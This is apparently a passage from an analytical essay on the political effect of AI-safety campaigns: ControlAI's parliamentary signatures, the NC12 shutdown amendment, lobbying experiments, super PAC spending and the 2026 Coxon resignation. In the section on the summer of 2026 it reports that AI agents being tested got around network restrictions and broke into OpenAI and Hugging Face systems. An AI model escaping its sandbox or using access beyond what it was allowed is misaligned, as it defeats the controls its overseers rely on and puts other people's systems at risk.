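- 90 later meetings produced the other 55, or about 61%

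The pitch may have improved, AI may have become a bigger issue, or a list with many names may have been easier to join. Some early contacts may also have signed months after their meeting.

By the same arithmetic, about 47 of the 125 signatures did not come from persuading someone in a meeting. Some politicians signed by email or before the meeting had properly started. ControlAI's British subscribers, about 50,000 people, had sent over 10,000 emails to politicians, and the evaluation attributes 5 to 10 signatures to those emails, or one signature per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If each email took a minute, each signature took supporters 17 to 33 hours. At that rate, the 2,000 emails from the Siliconversations video would have produced one or two signatures, even if all of them had gone to British politicians. The estimate of 5 to 10 may be too low, because an email from a constituent can also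 persuade an MP to accept a briefing, and ControlAI would then probably attribute the signature to the briefing.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza's evaluation compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures was a lot. The monthly rates below are the evaluation's totals divided by each campaign's length. The last column also divides by the number of staff who worked on Parliament.

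| Campaign | What people did | Total | Per month | Per month per parliamentary staff member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on AI | 125 in 16 months | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 in 3.5 years | 9.8 | 0.5–1.0 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 in 12 months | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 in 5.5 years | 3.7 | 1.9–3.7 |
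| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against climate policies | 50 in 3 years | 1.4 | 0.7–2.8 |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups | 375 in 40 years | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a network of MPs | 80 in 15 years | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed a pledge for local councillors | 1,152 in 2 months | 576 | 192–576 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Pledged as voters | 223,737 in 12 months | 18,600 | Unknown |

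The councillors and voters aren't comparable with members of a parliament, which leaves six campaigns. ControlAI recruited faster than five of them, and its rate per staff member was high. But the evaluation's conclusion that it did so with fewer resources than any comparable campaign is doubtful, because Zero Hour had only one or two parliamentary staff and may have recruited more people per staff member. The long-running groups also look slower than they were, because a campaign signs up its most willing supporters first. The fairest comparison would be with each rival's first 16 months.

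The authors had reasons to favor ControlAI. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. They disclose all of this and published the work to invite criticism. For comparison, they chose well-known, relatively successful campaigns. That sets a demanding standard for speed, but it can't show how often a fast start leads to a law, because it leaves out campaigns that signed up dozens of MPs and then vanished.

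The evaluation rates ControlAI's request as difficult, but this is disputable. The statement opens by accurately reporting what scientists and company leaders have said. It also asserts that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, a strong claim for a politician to sign. But it asks Britain to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems rather than to impose a ban, which a member of the governing party can easily support. By contrast, Zero Hour asked MPs to back a specific bill, and opponents could attack every clause.

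The novelty of an issue can help a campaign as well as hinder it. ControlAI had to explain superintelligence from the beginning, but few MPs had a position to defend, and no party had told its members what to think.

Campaigns also lose supporters when lawmakers leave office. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's count of 125 stops two days before the Scottish and Welsh elections of May 2026, in which some of its signatories may have lost their seats.

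### Whether signatories do anything more

When ControlAI's statement had 112 signatories, a sceptic picked five MPs from the list at random and searched for what they had said about AI. He found one speech on superintelligence, by Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. For the other four he found nothing, or remarks about deepfakes and data centres. He doubted that an AI takeover was among the five issues any MP spent most time on. He also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a motion on the dangers of chatbots, nearly as many as the 35 who had by then signed ControlAI's statement, and inferred that it isn't hard to get signatures for an anti-AI statement.

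In a sample of only five MPs, finding one active signatory is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 70%. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact share, and ControlAI could answer it by publishing how many signatories have since spoken, tabled a question or sponsored an amendment.

ControlAI's side replied that the sceptic had missed the point. Policy experts had warned that politicians would refuse to discuss extinction and superintelligence, but over a hundred politicians had now signed a statement about both. The House of Lords had also held two debates. The sceptic admitted forgetting the debates, but noted that the Lords discusses five to ten issues every working day. Another commenter distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies making money. ControlAI answered that it aims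 for a series of public actions, each harder than the last.

The signatures are good evidence that British politicians will discuss extinction, but poor evidence that they will spend time or political capital on it. García Martínez's account also suggests a practical reason why they might not. An MP typically has three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in the office has time to follow up on AI.

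### The emergency shutdown amendment

The next step in ControlAI's series was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting essential services from attack. Sobel tabled it in March 2026 as New Clause 12. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the group's work with him on the proposal. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 other MPs as sponsors: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. About three-quarters of the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement did not sponsor the amendment, even if all 12 sponsors were signatories.

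The clause would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills. Ministers would have had to report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including "superintelligent AI".

ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said the power would also help if someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The proposal's wording doesn't clearly support this. It defines an emergency as a breach of important computer systems that an AI system contributed to. The AI system must already be available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so a dangerous model still in training would probably not be covered.

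The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists New Clause 12 among dozens of proposals that MPs discussed together. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs voted on three of these proposals and rejected all three. New Clause 12 was not among the three, so it fell without a vote and no MP had to oppose it publicly.

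A Liberal Democrat peer, Tim Clement-Jones, then proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the government's reply to the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the models elsewhere. The government's opposition made the power unlikely to become law.

In October, however, the government added a clause of its own to the bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that it gives ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, while Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn from AI-related cyber incidents. ControlAI could reasonably argue that its amendment had put AI on the agenda for this bill, but a sharp rise in attacks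 using AI that autumn gave ministers a strong reason to act even without the amendment. The case for ControlAI's influence would be much stronger if officials' drafts or emails from before the rise mentioned Sobel's clause.

### Experiments on contacting legislators

Randomised experiments avoid much of this uncertainty. Political scientists have run several in American legislatures, usually by choosing at random which legislators heard from the public.

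| Experiment | Design | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bergan (2009) | Supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill emailed randomly chosen state representatives in New Hampshire | Support about 20 percentage points higher |
| Bergan and Cole (2015) | Constituents phoned randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill | Support about 12 points higher |
| Butler and Nickerson (2011) | Half of New Mexico's state representatives received a poll of their own district on a proposed tax rebate | Their votes followed district opinion much more closely than other members' did |
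| Kalla and Broockman (2016) | A campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, and described the visitors either as donors or simply as constituents | Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for donors |

An effect of 12 points is large for a phone call. If a campaign got constituents to contact 50 undecided lawmakers and the Michigan result applied to them, about six more would vote its way, enough to decide a close vote.

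The true effect could be much smaller, though. Michigan has only 148 state legislators. With 74 in each group and opinion evenly split, the margin of error on a simple comparison is about 16 points, although researchers can reduce it by adjusting for how legislators voted in the past. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer reported four later lobbying experiments in two state legislatures and found no detectable effect.

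The bills in the successful experiments were also easier to support than a halt to AI development. Smoke-free workplaces and protection from bullying are familiar ideas, and neither threatens an industry that politicians are counting on for economic growth. A New Hampshire representative has only about 3,400 constituents, compared with about 760,000 for a member of Congress, so a few emails stand out more.

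Butler and Nickerson's result suggests that legislators often don't know what their voters think. An American study from 1963 measured the correlation between public opinion in a district and the representative's impression of it. The correlation was only 0.19 on foreign affairs, compared with 0.63 on civil rights, which people talked about much more. AI is a new issue, so politicians may well misjudge opinion on it too. Sending them local polls may not correct this. Kalla and Porter (2021) offered 2,346 state legislators detailed data on their own constituents' views. Only 11% looked at the data, and those who did were no better at estimating local opinion afterwards.

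The donor experiment suggests that a volunteer group asking for meetings starts at a disadvantage to an industry that funds election campaigns. But it measured access to lawmakers, not how they voted, and the campaign group chose which offices to approach.

None of these experiments compared form letters with personal ones, so most of the evidence on the difference comes from the people who read them. Congressional staff consistently say personal messages matter more. In one survey, 70% of offices said fewer than 50 personalised messages would be enough to make an undecided member consider doing what the senders asked. By some estimates, as many as 90% of the messages that reach legislators come from templates. Staff may overstate how carefully they read the rest. In her 2015 dissertation, Claire Abernathy tested several factors that might make messages more effective and found no difference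 for most of them.

Staff presumably value personal letters because they take effort to write, and tools such as PauseAI's Activoice reduce that effort. Legislators don't yet seem to distinguish AI-written letters from those written by people. Kreps and Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 state legislators, some written by people and some by the language model GPT-3, and the response rates differed by less than two percentage points. As legislators learn how little effort such letters take, they may start discounting all of them. A local detail that only the writer would know, or a request to meet in person, is harder to produce quickly.

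### Who defeated the ban on state AI laws?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many groups had campaigned against the ban, and supporters of AI regulation celebrated the vote as a rare victory.

One coalition's petition gathered 25,000 signatures in its first two weeks, according to *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* (MacKenzie, 2025), and more than 60,000 by 17 June, according to *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (Common Sense Media, 2025). The coalition also cited a poll in which 81% of voters agreed that the country shouldn't force states "to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The wording favoured the coalition's side, though opposition to the ban was probably widespread anyway.

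| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 16 May | 40 state attorneys general from both parties write to Congress against the ban |
| 22 May | The House passes the bill with the ban in it |
| 17 June | The petition has more than 60,000 signatures |
| 27 June | 17 Republican governors ask Senate leaders to remove the ban |
| 29 June | Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agrees with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions |
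| 30 June | Blackburn abandons the deal |
| 1 July | The Senate votes 99–1 for her amendment to remove the ban |

If signers were spread evenly across the population, about 1,300 lived in Tennessee. Blackburn could have known about the petition for at least 12 days before she agreed to the compromise, so by then it hadn't persuaded her to oppose every ban. She changed her mind within about a day of announcing the deal, after child-safety groups, musicians' representatives and conservative activists objected. Tennessee has a large music industry and a law against using AI to copy a singer's voice, and Blackburn had long campaigned for children's safety online. She said the compromise didn't protect those groups well enough.

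Governors and attorneys general had unusual influence because the ban would have taken power from their own states. The Republican governors also made it safe for Republican senators to oppose something the White House wanted. A public petition couldn't have done that as easily, because a Republican senator might assume that most signers were Democrats. Senate rules also limit what a budget bill can contain, so the ban's supporters had to rewrite it as a condition on federal broadband money, which gave senators from rural states another reason to worry.

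The 99–1 vote overstates the opposition to the ban. The outcome was still in doubt two days earlier, but once Blackburn withdrew her support, the ban's supporters expected to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the ban had a 60% chance of failing on 29 June and would have had a 57% chance without the petition. The petition's effect would then be three percentage points. An estimate of this kind is the most accurate way to state a campaign's contribution to a victory like this. A three-point increase in the chance of defeating a ten-year ban could still be worth far more than the petition cost. The petition may also have had indirect effects, for example by giving the coalition a list of people to call when the compromise appeared.

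I attribute the ban's defeat mostly to the governors, the attorneys general and Blackburn, because they acted closest to the decision and the ban directly affected their own powers or causes. Interviews with her staff could change that judgement. The victory was also incomplete, since in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The industry's access to British ministers

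AI companies and their allies also try to influence lawmakers. According to the evaluation of ControlAI, they had at least 530 meetings about AI with British ministers from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined. Twelve AI organisations also used outside lobbying firms, and some used three.

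The counts come from official disclosures, but they aren't directly comparable. ControlAI chose to brief ordinary MPs and peers, and nobody has to disclose those meetings, so companies may have had many of them too. Ministers also meet AI companies about investments, data centres and government contracts, so not every meeting was an attempt to weaken regulation. Meeting counts are also no better evidence of Google's influence than of ControlAI's.

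The figures help explain why 125 signatures led to so little legislation. The British government controls most of the Commons timetable and usually has a majority there. ControlAI persuaded politicians who could propose an amendment, while companies talked mainly to the people who could accept or reject it.

### Election spending in 2026

In the United States, AI companies and investors also spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, favors a single, light set of federal rules in place of state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

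A rival network, Public First, supports transparency rules and opposes blocking state laws. It is also partly funded by industry. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's main group, although HR NEWS (2026) adds that Anthropic gave the money on condition that the group not spend it on elections. Public First doesn't campaign for a pause, so its victories shouldn't be counted as support for one.

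| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Average spending per candidate backed | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |

The totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The averages are rough because some money was spent attacking opponents. Leading the Future's success rate was 85% and Public First's was 59%, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. So would some Public First winners, such as Scott Wiener in heavily Democratic San Francisco.

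Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. The group spent about $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June by roughly four points. Public First spent more supporting him, $13 million by one count and $15 million by another. The winner, Micah Lasher, had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and a $10 million effort backed by Michael Bloomberg. Many people still read the result as a warning to other lawmakers, though some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores, because he could present himself as the candidate the AI industry feared.

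After the primaries, both networks largely withdrew. Only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised by HR NEWS. One exception was South Carolina, where a group close to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into Republican senator Darline Graham's campaign (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Graham lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

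Democrats quickly described such results as a verdict on AI, and some of their winning candidates had campaigned against data centres. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare candidates who campaigned against the industry with similar Democrats who didn't.

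The advertisements make the results even harder to interpret. One of Leading the Future's first ads supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a Trump conservative. Gold (2025) noted in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the ad promoted American technology investment but didn't directly mention AI. Gober won his primary, but his voters can't have been endorsing an AI policy that the ad never described.

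The money may influence lawmakers more than voters. Meta has funded committees for state races in Texas and California, and Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) describes AI spending as partly a way of sending a message. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop an AI bill, and no record would show that the bill had ever been likely. Researchers could check whether members of Congress whom Leading the Future supported later vote differently on AI from similar members it ignored, but a difference might only mean that the group had picked people who already agreed with it.

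## A test case: the Anthropic resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning about AI on X that drew about 175 million views. No earlier resignation from an AI company had drawn nearly as many. The episode allows a fairly direct test of how attention turns into political change, because it has an exact starting date and pollsters, campaign groups and reporters recorded most of the later stages. But the date can mislead, because much of what people credited to the post had begun in the weeks before it.

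### The summer before the post

In July OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in a closed environment. The agents got around its network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Both companies disclosed the incident on 21 July. The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, puts the number of agents at over 1,200, while a Wall Street Journal story, available in Hindustan Times as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, reports hundreds.

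Politicians and AI researchers reacted within days. On 23 July Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the break-in. The same day Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act. In June he had released a 269-page draft of a broader AI law that would have required outside audits of the largest developers. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised the audits but expected House Democrats to oppose the bill, partly because they didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterms.

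On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Counts of the signatories range from 1,100 to 1,300. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter said that society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

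Meanwhile, Americans had turned against data centres. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites three separate trackers showing that opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of the year. In August, Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had earlier welcomed the industry, froze new data centre connections to the state's grid.

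In the week before Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The AI newsletter thezvi reports that Casar had become worried about extinction by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. So by 7 September Congress already had a bill for emergency shutdowns and a proposal for a ban. An evaluator who looked only at the proposals in Congress a month later would credit the post with both.

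### What 175 million views amounted to

Coxon was 27 and had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He proposed government intervention or a slowdown that all the companies agreed on.

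Two earlier resignations are natural comparisons. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".

| Resignation | Date | Views on X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
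| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | About 175 million |

Coxon's post got nearly 30 times as many views as Leike's, and most of them came quickly. Axios' *Scoop*, based on an interview Coxon gave the day after he posted, reported over 115 million views, about two-thirds of the 173 million the post had reached by 25 September.

X counts a view each time a post is displayed, so one person can account for several views, but Lichtenberg treats the views as more than 100 million accounts. If people looked at each display for one second, 175 million views would add up to about 49,000 hours, slightly less than the watch time of the ten-minute video with a million views discussed earlier. Some people will have read the whole thread several times, and others heard about Coxon only from television, but 175 million is a poor guide to how many people took in his argument.

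It isn't clear how far the post spread from person to person, because only X has the data to check. According to the Stanford Review, Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers when he posted, so he couldn't have broadcast the message himself. Three accounts shared it within 15 minutes, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI. Eventually 27 members of Congress shared it. The post seems to have spread more through a series of broadcasts by large accounts, helped by X's recommendation system, than through a long chain of ordinary users.

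Few protests get coverage on both Fox News and MSNBC, but within two days Coxon had featured on both, as well as on CBS News and in Wired and the Wall Street Journal.

### Why this resignation took off

Timing is the most common explanation. Lichtenberg points out that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, there was no public backlash for his warning to build on. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that the Hugging Face incident and AI's recent successes in mathematics had made the public more receptive than it was to earlier warnings.

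This explanation fits Hinton and Leike well, but the July letter less well. The letter had over a thousand signatories, who were more senior than Coxon, and it was published a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, when most Americans already opposed data centres. It still drew much less attention. Part of the difference may be that "kill us all" is easier to repeat than a request for the option of buying time, and that one man quitting his job is a simpler story than a list of names.

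Coxon's colleagues also backed him up, which is unusual when someone attacks an employer. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied by the next morning that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account. Their support made it hard to dismiss him as a disgruntled employee and gave reporters a second story. But the colleagues may have spoken up partly because the post was already spreading, in which case their support was both a cause and a result of its success.

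The money Coxon gave up probably mattered less at the start, because he told Axios about it the day after he posted, when the post had already spread widely. He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay six before they receive any of their shares. Giving up those shares makes his sincerity more credible, though he kept his stake in OpenAI.

The remaining explanation is chance. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety since 2023, and one of them, Coxon's, drew wide attention. With so few cases, almost any difference between Coxon and the others can look like the reason. As in the Music Lab experiment, a little early popularity may have been enough to make one of several similar warnings much more popular than the rest.

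Probably the summer's events made it possible for some warning to draw a very large response, and luck and early amplification decided which one did. Lambert notes that nobody involved, including Coxon, seems to have expected the post to spread so widely. A campaign that arranged another resignation with the same wording and a newspaper interview couldn't count on a tenth of the views.

### From viewers to volunteers

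PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups are the best available measure of commitment. According to the Guardian article that Formosa Deportiva reposted, sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. These figures presumably came from PauseAI.

That is about 580 more volunteers than expected at the previous rate, or one extra volunteer for every 300,000 views. The rate is tiny, but Coxon hadn't asked anyone to join PauseAI, and most people who saw his post had probably never heard of it. PauseAI also organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which may have brought in some of the 580. Dividing the number of extra volunteers by the number of visitors to PauseAI's website would give a better conversion rate.

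PauseAI doesn't appear to have published weekly figures after the peak. The Guardian's article does allow a rough estimate, because it also mentions a fourfold jump in sign-ups during August and September. Suppose this compares the two months with the earlier rate of about 50 a week:

- 50 a week for 8.7 weeks = about 435 sign-ups
- four times that = about 1,740
- 1,740 minus the 681 = about 1,060, or roughly 140 a week in the other weeks

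On that reading, the peak lasted only about a week, and sign-ups then fell most of the way back. But the Guardian may have meant something else by "fourfold", and signing up doesn't mean that someone has done any volunteer work.

Later evidence, including the turnout at PauseAI's November march in London, is consistent with modest growth. All three marchers Yeni Şafak quoted worried about extinction or loss of control, much as Coxon did. The people PauseAI's Joseph Miller met while leafleting outside a London underground station talked more about declining thinking skills in schools and sloppy AI work in offices.

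The attention does not seem to have brought in much money. In late November, eleven weeks after the post, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) still described grassroots groups as badly underfunded and in need of donations within weeks. Gates used to run such a group and most of the groups wrote their own entries, so the roundup is partly an appeal for funds. But the appeal would be hard to explain if the groups had received a lot of money in small donations in September.

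Individual stories show how hard it is to attribute a recruit to one event. The Guardian's reporter met Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who helped Pull the Plug disrupt an industry dinner, her first direct action. She had joined after a summer of growing alarm, first over the Hugging Face incident and then over Coxon, and she might not know herself whether she would have joined without him.

### A jump in salience without a rise in fear

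About a week after the post, David Shor of Blue Rose Research wrote that the salience of AI had risen as much in the past week as in the previous year. When someone asked where that put AI among voters' concerns, he said it ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026, however, found that 62% of Americans were afraid of losing control of AI, about the same as in August 2025. One might expect that share to have risen if the post and the events of the summer before it had alarmed the public.

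Both findings can be true, because Reuters/Ipsos asked people whether they were afraid and Shor measured how much the issue mattered to them. Suppose 62 of 100 voters fear losing control of AI. In August 2025 two of the 62 consider it one of the most important issues facing the country, and after Coxon's post six do. Salience has tripled, but a pollster who asks about fear still gets 62. The post would have changed what some already worried people thought about most without persuading anyone new.

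The ranking is also compatible with a large jump, because an issue that starts near the bottom can gain a great deal and still trail the cost of living and healthcare. The two polls also cover different periods. Fear could have risen in September 2026 and dropped back by October, and a comparison of August 2025 with October 2026 would miss that.

It is uncertain whether the gain in salience lasted. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites two polls from late October, seven weeks after the most viewed warning about AI, in which few voters put the subject first. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let voters answer in their own words, under 0.5% named AI or data centres as the issue that would decide their vote. That put the subject joint 19th, while the economy came first with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the most important problem facing the country.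 Neither question matches Shor's, so these results can't show a decline from September.

Comparing different polls doesn't help much either. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, lists five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Differences in wording caused at least part of that 22-point spread, so comparing such polls would not reveal a five-point shift after 8 September. The Politico and CBS polls taken in the following ten days have the same limitation.

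### What politicians did

Politicians in Washington from both parties responded quickly. Within about two days Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". Ro Khanna, a Democrat, proposed a new federal agency for AI, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, had planned to meet one representative and ended up meeting about six, who came in and out asking how much time was left and what they should do.

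These are real changes in access and attention. The table shows what had happened to the main proposals by early December and whether each was under way before the post.

| Step | Under way before 8 September? | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Yes, introduced on 23 July | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte) | Yes, amended version introduced on 23 July | Not law |
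| US ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Yes, announced the week before | Not law |
| British ban on superintelligence (Sobel) | Almost certainly, since it became public on about the day of the post | Not law |
| Bill on testing for nuclear and biological risks (Klobuchar) | Unclear | Not law |
| Select committee on AI in the House | Yes, two Democrats had raised it with their leader the week before | A matter for the new House in January |
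| Senate hearing on rogue AI agents | The Hugging Face incident was its main subject | Held |
| White House accord with AI companies | No, signed on 29 September | In force but voluntary |

The British bill does not appear to have been a response to Coxon's resignation. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the emergency shutdown amendment, proposed to ban any system that "could disempower state authorities". Time covered the bill on the Tuesday, apparently the day Coxon posted, which would have left too little time to draft it in response. Common Dreams reported it a few days after the resignation, in an article about growing calls for regulation, so a reader could mistake it for a response.

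The Hugging Face incident was at least as important in prompting the Senate hearing. Josh Hawley, a Republican whose subcommittee oversees disaster management, had told OpenAI in the week of the post that he was investigating the break-in. An observer who posts as Tenobrus watched the hearing, which lasted about two and a half hours, and was surprised by how well the senators knew the details. One senator asked whether Congress should outlaw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Tenobrus, who was clearly hoping for tougher laws, came away "incredibly encouraged", although a hearing can help lead to a bill without committing anyone to vote for it.

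The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became widely known in the autumn, but it too had begun earlier, in the summer, according to CBS News.

The White House accord is the most plausible effect of the September alarm, because it began afterwards and went against what the president had been saying. A week after the post, Trump wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). Two weeks later he signed an agreement with leading AI companies. In October a task force called the Super Intelligence Force met, ordered a report on AI risks and asked for an incident-reporting system (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and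 hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

Some of this might have happened without the post. Trump had already signed an order for voluntary testing in June, so the accord extended an approach his administration had chosen before Coxon became known. The companies' own leaders were asking for rules by then, and an election was five weeks away. The post may have brought the accord forward or given it more content, but the accord doesn't include the limit on the pace of development that Coxon wanted.

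### Companies that agreed to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within hours. Campaigners had spent three years asking chief executives to say something like this.

But Amodei had signed the July letter, and Anthropic had called in June for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Altman soon said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would stay rapid. Kokotajlo complained that Amodei was waiting for others instead of slowing down first.

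*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. There was no visible slowdown after the September debate, though Anthropic might have gone faster still without it. So far, the evidence is mostly of changes in what companies say, which are a weaker political effect than changes in what they do.

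### What the midterms show about AI

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 55 or 56 of the 100 Senate seats, depending on the count. Many candidates had attacked AI companies or data centres, and AI safety groups celebrated.

Voters were uneasy about AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. In another poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure is compatible with the New York Times/Siena result of under 0.5%, because its question let people call every issue a major factor, while the Times/Siena question allowed only one. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* acknowledges that more voters named corruption, the cost of living, the war in Iran and immigration enforcement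 as major factors.

Brad Carson, who leads the pro-regulation funding network Public First, argues that a small group of intense voters can still decide elections. This is possible in close races. If 0.5% of voters switch candidates because of AI, the margin moves by one percentage point, since one side loses what the other gains. That is enough to decide some House races. A shift that small can't explain an 11-point Democratic win in Texas, and some of the intense voters would have chosen the same candidate anyway.

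Campaign spending is perhaps better evidence that politicians took the issue seriously. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. But most of the messages Hashim and colleagues describe were about data centres and tax breaks for their owners, and local votes on data centres went heavily against the industry. Opposition to data centres over noise and higher electricity bills was growing months before Coxon resigned. The center says it is difficult to tell how much the risks of AI affected anyone's vote.

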